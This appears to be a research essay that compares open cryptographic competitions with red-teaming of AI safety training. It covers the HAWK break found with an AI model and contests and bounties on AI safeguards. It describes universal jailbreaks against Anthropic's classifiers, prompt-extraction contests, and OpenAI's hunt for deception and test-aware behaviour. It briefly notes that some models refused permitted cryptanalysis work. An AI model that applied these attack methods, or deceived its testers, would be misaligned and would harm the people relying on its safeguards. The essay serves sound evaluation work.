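
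### Why language models make this harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than earlier problems were. They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Much of the earlier research concerned image classifiers. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, such as 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier chose the wrong class. Anyone could check the result and compare two defences on the same terms, yet researchers had not solved this toy problem after ten years.

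With a language model, "harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker can type anything. Rando and colleagues mention a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The answer is harmful, but the user has learned nothing, and researchers have no common rule on whether this counts as an attack. The illustrative claim's wording excludes it. It is also hard to know whether a test came near the worst case. Software could find very strong attacks on image classifiers automatically, but when Rando and colleagues wrote, people working by hand were still finding better attacks on language models than software could.

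The grading method can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Testers commonly use a second language model to grade the first model's answers, and a developer may protect the first model with a filter that works in much the same way as the grader. The filter will then block nearly everything the grader would have flagged, so the defence will get an almost perfect score even if both miss the same harmful answers.

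Rando and colleagues also consider several objections. Some researchers think language models are easier to secure than image classifiers because certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, are wrong in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers that are each harmless alone. Others say newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the best ones. A third objection is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones.

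They advise keeping two kinds of research apart. Research showing that a product can cause serious harm need not define harm precisely, but research meant to measure scientific progress should address a narrow, formally defined problem. The illustrative claim belongs to the second kind. Its limits on tasks, hours and queries are as artificial as the limit on pixels, and they likewise allow a fair comparison between techniques. The developer would have to argue separately that the 40 tasks represent the harm people care about, and that real attackers have no more time than the testers.

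### What cipher designers hand over

Each team that entered NIST's signature process had to submit a written specification, working code and a set of sample inputs with the correct outputs, so that attackers could check their own copies. According to *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024), the teams also had to summarise the known attacks and estimate how hard each would be to carry out. NIST checked the 50 submissions it received only for completeness and posted the 40 that passed, leaving their security to be tested in the attack phase. AI developers could easily publish a similar summary of known attacks, so that outsiders don't repeat what the company's own red team has already tried.

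Attackers can build weakened versions of a cipher themselves by leaving out rounds, but designers sometimes set graded challenges. Hall and colleagues give the example of RSA, a company whose encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 1991 it announced prizes for factoring numbers of various sizes. Researchers could start with the small ones, and by 2000 had factored one of 512 bits.

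Unlike a cipher, safety training has no rounds to leave out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists some partial substitutes: copies of the model saved at different points in training, a "helpful-only" version without the training against harm, and a system with its filters switched off. Testers can use these to find out what each layer of protection contributes. However, they do not form an even scale as a cipher's rounds do, so testers cannot work out a security margin from them.

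### Levels of access to an AI system

Charnock and colleagues discuss tests of what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, but the same three levels of access apply to tests of a safety technique. With black-box access, testers send queries and see the answers. With grey-box access, they also see some internal values, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or can train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they see all the internal values and can change the model as they like.

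These labels are not yet standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, source code and company records. It also puts helpful-only models and further training in that category, whereas Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models as black-box access and further training as grey-box. A developer who reports a test should therefore list exactly what the testers received.

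| What attackers receive | What they can find out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Whether a particular attack works on what customers use | They cannot separate the model's training from its filters |
| Queries without filters, and a helpful-only version | Whether the safety training prevents harm the model could otherwise cause | A tester could misuse the unprotected versions |
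| Internal values and further training, on the developer's servers | Whether harmful abilities remain behind the refusals | Leaks could expose the model's design or the filters' weak points |
| Downloadable weights | The same, and anyone can repeat the test on an unchanging model | Anyone can strip out the protection, and the developer cannot recall the model |
| A small research prototype with its data and code | Whether the method itself works, and whether others can reproduce it | The result may not hold for the full-sized product |
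| The safety training data | Whether the model refuses only what resembles its training examples | Attackers learn what the training left out |

Testers who can only query a model can prove that a failure exists, but they have poor evidence that none does, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues report that attacks using a model's internals have uncovered dangerous behaviour that queries missed entirely. But such access is risky for the company. Testers may be able to work out a model's size and structure from the probabilities it returns, and a leaked report on a filter's weaknesses would help real attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can largely contain these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, logging what testers do and giving them accounts that expire.

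Downloadable weights suit independent testers best. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, observed that much of the independent research at the time used Meta's Llama 2, because researchers could run it on their own computers without fear of losing an account. But the weights are just as convenient for people who want to cause harm. An attack on a candidate cipher hurts nobody because the cipher doesn't protect anything yet, but a released model is already in use, so an attacker can exploit a newly found weakness the same day.

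A research prototype is the closest equivalent to a candidate cipher. The developer would apply the safety training method to a small model with little dangerous knowledge, release everything, and advise against using the model for real work. Outsiders could then repeat the whole training, which they cannot do for a leading model because a single run may cost millions of dollars. However, the prototype is a different model from the product, whereas a published cipher is the same wherever people use it. A successful attack on the prototype would be a good reason to doubt the method, but a failed attack would be much weaker evidence that the method works on a larger model, which may understand requests that the prototype could not follow.

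Access also includes time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and find only the obvious weaknesses. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the evaluators saw. The developer can avoid this by freezing the model, but that delays the release.

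### What AI developers can take from security practice

Hall and colleagues think AI developers can learn most from security engineers about threat models and outside scrutiny. With a good threat model, a reader who thinks of a new attack can look up whether the system is supposed to withstand it. They describe NIST's public competitions as an essential step before new cryptography goes into wide use. Companies rely on the results even when they keep the rest of their systems secret. An AI company could similarly publish its safety training method while keeping other parts of the product secret.

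Most people who rely on encryption cannot judge it themselves, but they benefit because specialists have examined it in the open. Hall and colleagues expect the same to hold for AI. However, a company that only publishes its method may attract no attackers. The longer version of their paper repeats Schneier's caution that openness improves security only if people actually study the design and its developers fix the faults promptly.

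When training data is too private to publish, a company could release only the weights, allow only queries, or publish artificial data instead. Hall and colleagues warn that each of these can still expose private information. This may be less of a problem for safety training than for general training, at least where the developer wrote the examples for that purpose.

Attackers need the task list and the marking guide to know what they are trying to achieve, but a developer with the same list can train the model to refuse those 40 tasks and leave similar ones unprotected. It would be safer to publish the rule for choosing tasks with a few examples, and let an outside body draw the rest when testing begins. Cipher designers don't need this precaution because their claim covers every key and every message.

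Hall and colleagues list the speed of AI development as an objection that security engineers have faced before. Companies once released systems too quickly, serious flaws emerged, and the field gradually accepted that longer testing was worth the delay. Hall and colleagues concede that security never faced a comparable pace. NIST's first round of signature candidates lasted 15 months, and an AI company may replace its leading model several times in that period. A long attack phase therefore makes more sense for a training method that the company will use on many models than for any one model.

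They also mention a competing comparison with biosecurity, where flaws are hard to repair and governments carry more of the responsibility. Safety training is closer to biosecurity than to cryptography in how hard its flaws are to repair.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

Anyone can attack a published cipher without an account, but people who test a closed AI model usually have to work through the company's service and under its terms. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies in early 2024 and found that the terms of leading developers prohibited much of this research, because testers have to request outputs that the usage policies forbid. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work.

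Such rules distort the evidence as well as reducing it. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder attacks, waited to see what happened to others, or shared their findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they do not show how common the behaviour was. Still, a closed model may have few published attacks because of its terms of service rather than its strength.

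Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, and would give up claims against them under American computer-fraud and copyright law. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, would let them appeal suspensions and would restore accounts suspended by mistake. Universities or non-profits could vet the researchers so that the company does not choose its own critics.

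Several companies already had a legal safe harbour in 2024, but it mostly covered conventional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, a practice Longpre and colleagues wanted to end. After seeing an early draft of their proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to some research on model safety, though the wording left the scope somewhat unclear.

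Malicious users might pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that legal protection would be decided afterwards, based on what a person had done, so anyone who caused harm would lose it. This works less well for blocking accounts, because a company has to decide while the requests are still coming in, and a tester's requests may look exactly like an attacker's. Vetting researchers beforehand helps, but it brings back some of the gatekeeping that the proposal was meant to remove. A company also cannot protect anyone from criminal law, which in some countries forbids generating certain images even for a test.

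According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside access in January 2026 still depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to queries. The European code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it in practical terms. A safe harbour would not solve this, because it protects people who test what they can already reach but does not oblige a company to give them more access. Companies also revise their terms, so the 2024 survey cannot be relied on to show what a particular company now allows. Anyone organising an attack phase should obtain written permission that specifies the model version, the accounts, the forbidden outputs that testers may try to produce, and the testers' right to publish what they find.

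## How long attackers need: the record of the cipher competitions

Whoever runs an attack phase must decide when a candidate has survived long enough. The best evidence on this comes from the open competitions NIST has run since 1997. Most candidates with a known practical attack left in the first or second round, but some flaws stayed hidden for years. In 2026, people using AI models began to find such flaws within days, so the older record may be a poor guide to how long future attack phases should last.

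### How NIST runs a competition

NIST starts with a call for submissions that states what NIST wants, what each submission must contain and how the candidates will be compared. For the additional signature schemes, it published the call in September 2022, closed submissions in June 2023 and opened the accepted candidates to public comment a month later. According to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, an attacker files an official comment on a candidate, and NIST posts every relevant comment in full. Comments from subscribers to its public mailing list also go to the whole list, where the designers can answer.

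At the end of each round, NIST drops some candidates and gives its reasons in a status report. Alagic and colleagues, reporting on the first round, ranked security first, then cost and speed, then qualities such as simplicity and flexibility. They weighed the amount and quality of the analysis behind each candidate as well as the attacks, so the absence of known attacks counted for less if few people had studied the candidate. Their report concentrates on why NIST kept 14 schemes, one of them a merger of two entrants, so anyone who wants to learn from the 25 entrants NIST dropped has to read the attack papers.

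Designers may change their schemes between rounds. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) invited all nine remaining teams to submit updated specifications and code, and estimated that the round would take about two years. More than a year into the second round, Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025) still asked the mailing list, on NIST's behalf, for more attacks and for errors in the specifications and proofs.

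### Entrants, finalists and early casualties

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collected the losing candidates from four NIST competitions to test AI models on them. With the winners and the newer signature competition included, the fields of candidates shrank as follows.

| Competition | Years | Candidates in each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (block ciphers) | 1997–2000 | 15, 5 | Rijndael |
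| SHA-3 (hash functions) | 2008–2012 | 51, 14, 5 | Keccak |
| Lightweight encryption | 2019–2023 | 56, 32, 10 | Ascon |
| Post-quantum | from 2016 | 69, 26, 15, 4 | Four schemes in 2022, a fifth in 2025 |
| Additional signatures | from 2022 | 40, 14, 9 | Still running |

NIST eliminated ten AES candidates in the first round, for different reasons. Cryptographers found an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the 1998 conference in Ventura. LOKI97 was broken within months. Others, such as CAST-256 and E2, faced no serious attack but had no clear advantage over faster or more compact rivals. Elimination is therefore a poor sign that a cipher was weak, and cryptographers tend to stop looking for weaknesses in a cipher once it is eliminated. Fluri and colleagues note that schemes dropped early have often received little attention since, and that there may be practical attacks on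 them that nobody has looked for.

### Why people attack without pay

NIST has its own analysts but depends mostly on outsiders, whom it does not pay. In May 2026 it wrote that the security of two candidates needed to be better understood. Daniel Apon replied on NIST's mailing list that this work seemed to be up to "the international research community", with NIST acting as judge.

Many of these outsiders are academics, who need publications. An attack on a prominent candidate makes a good paper because its importance is obvious and other people can often check it by running a program. Some outsiders also have entries of their own. Ward Beullens published attacks on Rainbow and WalnutDSA, two signature schemes in the post-quantum competition, and belongs to the teams behind three of the nine third-round candidates in the newer competition. Designers also publish attacks on their own schemes,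 partly because they would rather find a fault themselves.

Prizes seem to matter less. In his conference talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) recalls that the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered up to $10,000 each in 2023 and 2024 for solving graded challenges based on the McEliece encryption scheme. In 2026 he solved five that were far harder than any solved by the deadline. They would have earned him $50,000 two years earlier, but he published the keys without payment.

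An AI developer who publishes a safety training method can't count on outsiders having the same motives to attack it. Few of them have a rival method, and an attack on one version of a model may be out of date before a journal publishes it.

### When the breaks came

Fluri and colleagues' benchmark contains 183 NIST candidates, 47 of which have a known attack that runs quickly in practice. All but one of the 47 had left their competitions by the end of the second round. This suggests that two rounds remove most of the badly flawed schemes, but the count slightly overstates how well the process works. Rainbow, for example, reached the third round before Beullens showed how to break it, but it is not among the 47 because the attack runs too slowly.

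The exception is SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key. It had reached the fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in the summer of 2022, more than five years after NIST opened the process. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack took an hour on a laptop. SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two mathematical curves, but it also required each party to publish extra information about its own map. The attack exploited that information. Nobody has shown that the map is easy to find without it. SQIsign, a signature scheme from the same branch of mathematics, is still a candidate.

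SIKE survived for five years before it was completely broken, and no earlier attack had come close to its real parameters. There is usually more warning with a block cipher, because an attack's progress can be measured by the number of rounds it breaks. LOKI89's margin, for example, shrank to five rounds and then to two. A safety-trained model, like SIKE, has no rounds to measure progress by, so an AI developer should also expect a total break with little warning.

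### HAWK: three years of review and 60 hours

HAWK is a signature scheme by ten cryptographers, among them Léo Ducas of Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI. Its signatures are only 555 bytes, and it signs quickly using whole-number arithmetic. It uses lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The designers disguise a very simple grid. The public key gives the lengths of a skewed set of vectors that generate the grid, and the angles between them. The secret key gives the same vectors in the grid's natural coordinates, and anyone who can work these out from the public key can sign messages.

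To rule out forgery, the designers also assumed that an attacker who has seen many short vectors of the disguised grid still cannot find another. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry, a way of moving the grid onto itself, that broke this assumption as stated. For the second round the HAWK team amended the definition so that vectors obtained through this symmetry no longer counted as new. Saarinen observes that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over the years while the problem they rely on became "less clean".

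van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, found the amended definition plausible. (Pulles is one of the ten designers.) But they also proved that if an attacker could find one further symmetry, of a suitable kind, key recovery would shrink to a problem in half as many dimensions, and HAWK would lose half its bits of security. They knew of no such symmetry and concluded that HAWK itself was unaffected.

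On May 14, 2026, NIST advanced HAWK to the third round, as the only lattice scheme left. It praised HAWK's performance and asked for more analysis of its key-recovery problem in the particular number system that HAWK uses. By then the public had been able to attack HAWK for almost three years. (Anthropic describes this as two rounds of expert review over two years.)

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* supplied the missing symmetry. Straznickas and Weis, who work at Anthropic, found it with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models. HAWK builds its coordinates from powers of a number ζ, and replacing ζ with −ζ leaves the arithmetic valid. Comparing the secret key with its −ζ version would yield the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had described. The attacker does not have the secret key, but the result of the comparison is also one of the shortest vectors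 in a second lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. The attacker finds that lattice's shortest vectors, picks out the right one, and follows van Gent and Pulles's method to an equivalent signing key.

The work needed to find shortest vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for attackers, the search needs 129 dimensions instead of the 211 they had assumed. By Anthropic's figures, this reduces the work from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Straznickas and Weis put the earlier figure at 2^62 for a single search. Their program recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each in a few hours on one 96-core server.

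The versions meant for real use remain far out of reach, but they no longer meet NIST's requirements:

| Version | Designers' estimate | After the attack, at most | Minimum for its category |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates | 2^143 gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 gates | 2^182 gates | 2^272 gates |

The attack figures are cautious because Straznickas and Weis counted every search their proof might require. Using the less strict method of HAWK's designers, they estimate about 2^81 and 2^147, with exponents close to half the original number of bits.

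Anthropic reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at its usual prices for model access. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on project management, such as how the model should keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One classed the decisive idea as infeasible, but a second made it work, and the two reached the same conclusion after exchanging messages.

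Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they reviewed the work before it appeared on July 28. They withdrew HAWK the next day. According to The Hacker News, they reasoned that the obvious remedies, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. NIST had asked every lattice scheme for at least one large performance advantage over both lattice signatures it had already chosen, and doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but removed that advantage. Moving to a different number system would avoid this attack, though Straznickas and Weis expect a weaker, related attack to work there.

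Cryptographers had come close without AI. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that nearly succeeded, and van Gent says that only one modest step was missing. Ducas says the last step is often easier because the direction is already clear. Mureau and Pellet-Mary's *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), posted on July 30, describes a different attack on HAWK that needs about three quarters of the previously proven number of dimensions rather than half. HAWK's security would probably have been in doubt within the year anyway. But NIST expected the third round to last until 2028, and if the field had moved slightly more slowly, it might not have found the attack until after standardisation.

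### What survival is worth when the attackers have AI

The years a scheme has survived count as evidence because they stand in for the effort put into attacking it, which is hard to observe. HAWK shows that time and effort can be only loosely related. Van Gent and Pulles described in May 2025 the piece that was missing, and nobody found it for a year, although a week's work was enough. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of known tools. He thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

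If he is right, a scheme that survived until 2025 has been tested less thoroughly than its age suggests, and a month of attack with strong models may now be a better test than a year without them. The doubt also applies to cryptography already in use, in which unreleased models had found weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

*CryptanalysisBench*, released in July 2026, looks beyond one famous case to 191 tasks, each built around a real scheme. An AI model receives the source code and tries to write a program that defeats the scheme. A separate computer holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow, and the program must succeed again with fresh keys. In tasks where a guess could succeed, the program must win at least 17 of 20 trials, which guessing alone would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

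Fluri and colleagues tested five models, which broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The models might have remembered some of these attacks from their training data, so the benchmark includes AIMer, a signature scheme whose main attack was published only in May 2026. Extra tests ran six models on AIMer under several conditions. Four of them recovered its secret under at least one condition, using a different method from the published attack.

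The other 142 schemes had no known attack fast enough to count as practical here. The models broke 14 of them at full strength, but ten of these breaks exploited programming errors in the submitted code and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only two exploited real design flaws. One was in SpoC, an encryption scheme from the lightweight competition that had survived the first round. Its designers had left out a scrambling step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty, so an attacker can recover the entire 128-bit key with two queries. Two models found the flaw independently, and Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of it.

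None of the five models broke SIKE, even though the attack on it had been public for four years. The models usually identified the right weakness in a scheme but ran out of time before they could write a working program to exploit it. A scheme that survives the benchmark has therefore withstood only a fairly short attack by models that often fail at the last stage.

AI attackers make effort easier to state. An organiser can report that spending $100,000 to run a given model on a candidate turned up nothing, and someone else can repeat the test with a newer model. But ten runs of the same model are not equivalent to ten independent experts, because all of them may stop at the same point. In Anthropic's work on seven-round AES, the model's early answers were that there was nothing to find, and it made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep trying. Some models also refuse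 the task. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the companies' safeguards blocked the work. A report that "AI found no attack" may therefore mean only that the model refused to look for one.

More attackers also produce more false alarms. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would need computation growing so slowly with HAWK's size that no reasonable increase in size could have made HAWK secure. The attack depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen built much of it with AI assistance in about two days and tested two of the assumptions. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on the smallest version and in none of 51 on the next size up. He published his refutation ten days after the claim, and Cong Ling, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote to NIST's mailing list that "humans are slower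 than AI".

Such checks are easy when the attack can be run. Straznickas and Weis could hand over a program that recovers keys. But nobody can run the AES attack in full, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Green expects checking to be the bottleneck for some time. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Saarinen has argued that anyone announcing an AI-assisted attack should supply either a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller version.

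### Bernstein's criticisms of competitions

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who has entered several competitions, doubts that they reduce the risk of choosing a weak algorithm as reliably as people assume (*Cryptographic competitions*, 2020).

One of his concerns is that competitions attract too many entries for the few people able to analyse them. If a single team had tried to study each of NIST's additional signature schemes in turn, it would have had 11 days for each of the 40 in the first round and 39 days for each of the 14 in the second. NIST's answer is to narrow the field, which would leave the team 81 days for each of the nine in the third. NIST has also said that it is unlikely to standardise any of the multivariate schemes without a further round. These steps allow more study of the schemes that survive, but NIST has to make its largest cut after the first round, when it knows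 least about the candidates.

Bernstein also objects to the pressure for speed. Anyone can measure how fast a scheme runs, but its security margin is partly a matter of judgement, so a designer who wants to win is tempted to give up some of the margin. HAWK fits this criticism closely. Ducas says that its designers deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency, knew that this was risky, and "went one step too far". But speed can also help security, because people often avoid slow cryptography or switch it off, which leaves them with no protection. Speed was also a factor when NIST chose Rijndael as AES over Serpent, a slower finalist with a larger margin, and more than 25 years later nobody has a practical attack on the full cipher. The developer of a safety training method faces a similar temptation, because lost usefulness shows up in every test, while a thin safety margin may not show up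 until someone attacks.

His third complaint is that scrutiny is uneven. Attackers choose their own targets and have good reason to prefer schemes that look breakable or are famous. Exploiting the flaw in SpoC took two queries and no advanced mathematics, yet nobody reported it during the competition or for years afterwards. NIST can consider how much analysis each candidate has received and ask for more, but it can't order anyone to do it. AI may help with this more than a longer schedule would. An organiser can spend the same amount running the same models against every candidate, including the obscure ones, and leave human experts free to follow up on the results.

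## Contests and bounties on AI safeguards

Few outsiders have the same motives for attacking an AI company's safeguards that cryptographers have for attacking ciphers, so organisers usually offer prize money and set a deadline. Attackers have found weaknesses in the safeguards in nearly every AI contest so far, but how much others can learn from the results depends on the rules.

### From watermarks to image classifiers

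Digital watermarking researchers held such contests first. A watermark is a hidden mark in an image or recording, and an attacker tries to remove it without spoiling the file. In events such as "Break Our Watermarking System", contestants exposed weak schemes, and others then designed better ones. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) showed in *Fraternal Twins* that attackers use much the same strategies against watermarks and machine learning. They called for a similar contest on machine learning, with stages that would give participants different amounts of knowledge.

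*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain announced in May 2017 for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Some teams submitted image classifiers, and others submitted programs that alter images slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. After three practice rounds, the organisers ran the final entries, 107 defences and 156 attacks, on 5,000 images they had kept secret.

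The winning defence correctly classified an average of 95 per cent of the altered images across all the attacks, but only 12 per cent against the attack that worked best on it. The defence with the best worst-case score, 54 per cent, finished only 24th because the organisers ranked entries by their average. A real attacker would use whatever works best, so worst-case accuracy would have been a better basis for the ranking. Even the 54 per cent probably overstates that defence's robustness, because the attackers could neither see nor query the defences they faced. Kurakin and colleagues thought a contest was less conclusive than a proof, but much more realistic than a designer's own tests.

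### Two contests in 2024

The closest AI counterpart to a cipher competition took place at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams first built defences and later attacked one another's. Each defence had to stop a language model, either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions. Teams could add their own instructions and two filters. The organisers also tested whether the model still answered ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of the 72 defences.

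Attackers could first explore each defence freely with practice secrets. In the scored stage they faced one fixed secret, had ten guesses and lost points for every conversation. A guess was either right or wrong, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, though only 4 per cent of their 137,063 conversations succeeded. Two of the three teams that won prizes for defence also won prizes for attack.

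The attackers did not see the designs of the defences, but Debenedetti and colleagues report that the most successful attackers worked out exactly how the defences functioned. Hiding the design therefore gave little protection, as Kerckhoffs would have expected. The result is also discouraging for filtering harmful answers, because these defenders knew exactly which six characters to protect, whereas a filter has to recognise dangerous advice in any wording.

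The organisers released the defences, the conversations and the software. Participants had agreed to this beforehand. The organisers had no product to protect, and they thought the benefit to researchers outweighed the small risk of publishing attacks on such a narrow task.

A second contest in 2024, at DEF CON, tested a developer's written claims. According to CSET, whose account comes from a prizewinner, the target was a version of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a filter around it. The model's published description included statistical claims, such as that it would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about minority groups. Contestants had to show that the model failed more often than the description allowed, or in a way it did not mention, because a single bad answer could not refute a statistical claim.

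A panel judged the reports. On the second day, the organisers added a higher prize level that required hundreds of samples, and banned languages that the judges could not read. The winner of the prize for best single submission showed that the model gave false legal advice. The developers added a warning to the description, which made the claim more accurate but did not change the model.

### Anthropic's bounty on Constitutional Classifiers

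Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One filter checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports a bounty on a prototype that Anthropic had not yet put into use.

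Anthropic ran a bounty program to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get its guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It accepted 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them took an active part over two months. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and usually let them resubmit once after feedback. An answer counted if a grading program found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attacker got answered, and paid $95,000 in total.

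None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions, and nine covered more than six. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading program, so they probably overstate how much useful information got through. The organisers estimated from usage logs that the total effort was 4,720 hours, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417.

This is good evidence about the prototype, but Anthropic could not have sold it, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built less restrictive filters, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the new filters cut the success rate of prepared attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but the bounty's participants had never attacked them.

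The bounty also provided little evidence about safety training, because the filters accounted for nearly all of the protection. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' requests against different versions of the model. A model with neither filters nor safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them, one with safety training to 14 per cent, and one with both filters to 0.5 per cent.

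### Seven days in public

Anthropic next let anyone attack a version of the filters aimed at chemical weapons, from February 3 to 10, 2025. The company described this as a test before it used the method in its products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nearly 14,000 people tried the demonstration and 339 got past at least one of its eight questions. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours, roughly as much effort as the bounty had attracted in two months.

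For the first five days of Anthropic's demonstration, nobody got past all eight questions. Four participants did in the last two days, one with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. If it had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have reported that nobody had beaten the filters.

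Anthropic argues that real attackers would have a harder time because they would have no grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, and because the company could fix a weakness once it noticed an attack. During the demonstration, it left the filters unchanged so that participants could search a fixed target for weaknesses. Real attackers could, however, continue for longer than the week that participants had.

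Anthropic continued the bounty on later versions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further attacks had revealed two kinds of weakness in the earlier design, which judged requests and answers separately. They replaced it with a filter that reads each answer together with the request. To save computation, they then added a less demanding first filter, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the main one. In the final version, this first filter uses the model's internal activations.

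Attackers tried to get each version to answer eight questions. In the table, a serious find is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attempts | Serious finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
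| Cheap filter first, then the main one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first version did worse than the others, but there is only weak evidence that the final version is better than the third. At the third version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one find about half the time. The final version's only clear advantage is that it added far less computation than any earlier version. It refused 0.05 per cent of requests in real traffic, slightly more than the third version's 0.036 per cent.

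Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third version that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty's result therefore depends heavily on who takes part.

### OpenAI's challenge after release

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models with downloadable weights. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge on the smaller model the same day. According to Turkmenportal, a regional news site, teams of up to five people had 21 days and could submit one entry each, and a panel from OpenAI and other leading laboratories would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 apiece. More than 5,900 people took part and submitted over 600 entries,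 according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), the German research centre MCML's announcement of its own team's success.

The challenge had no fixed threshold for success. OpenAI wanted new kinds of failure, including deceiving users and behaving differently when tested. These failures are harder to specify than the ten questions in Anthropic's bounty, but they relate more closely to what developers mean by honest behaviour.

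In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the invitation but objected that OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model or impose safeguards on people who had downloaded it. She also asked for a public account of which findings led to changes. OpenAI explained the challenge's purpose by saying that each finding could become a reusable test and that thousands of independent people would notice subtle faults. Both benefits are real, but they mostly help later models.

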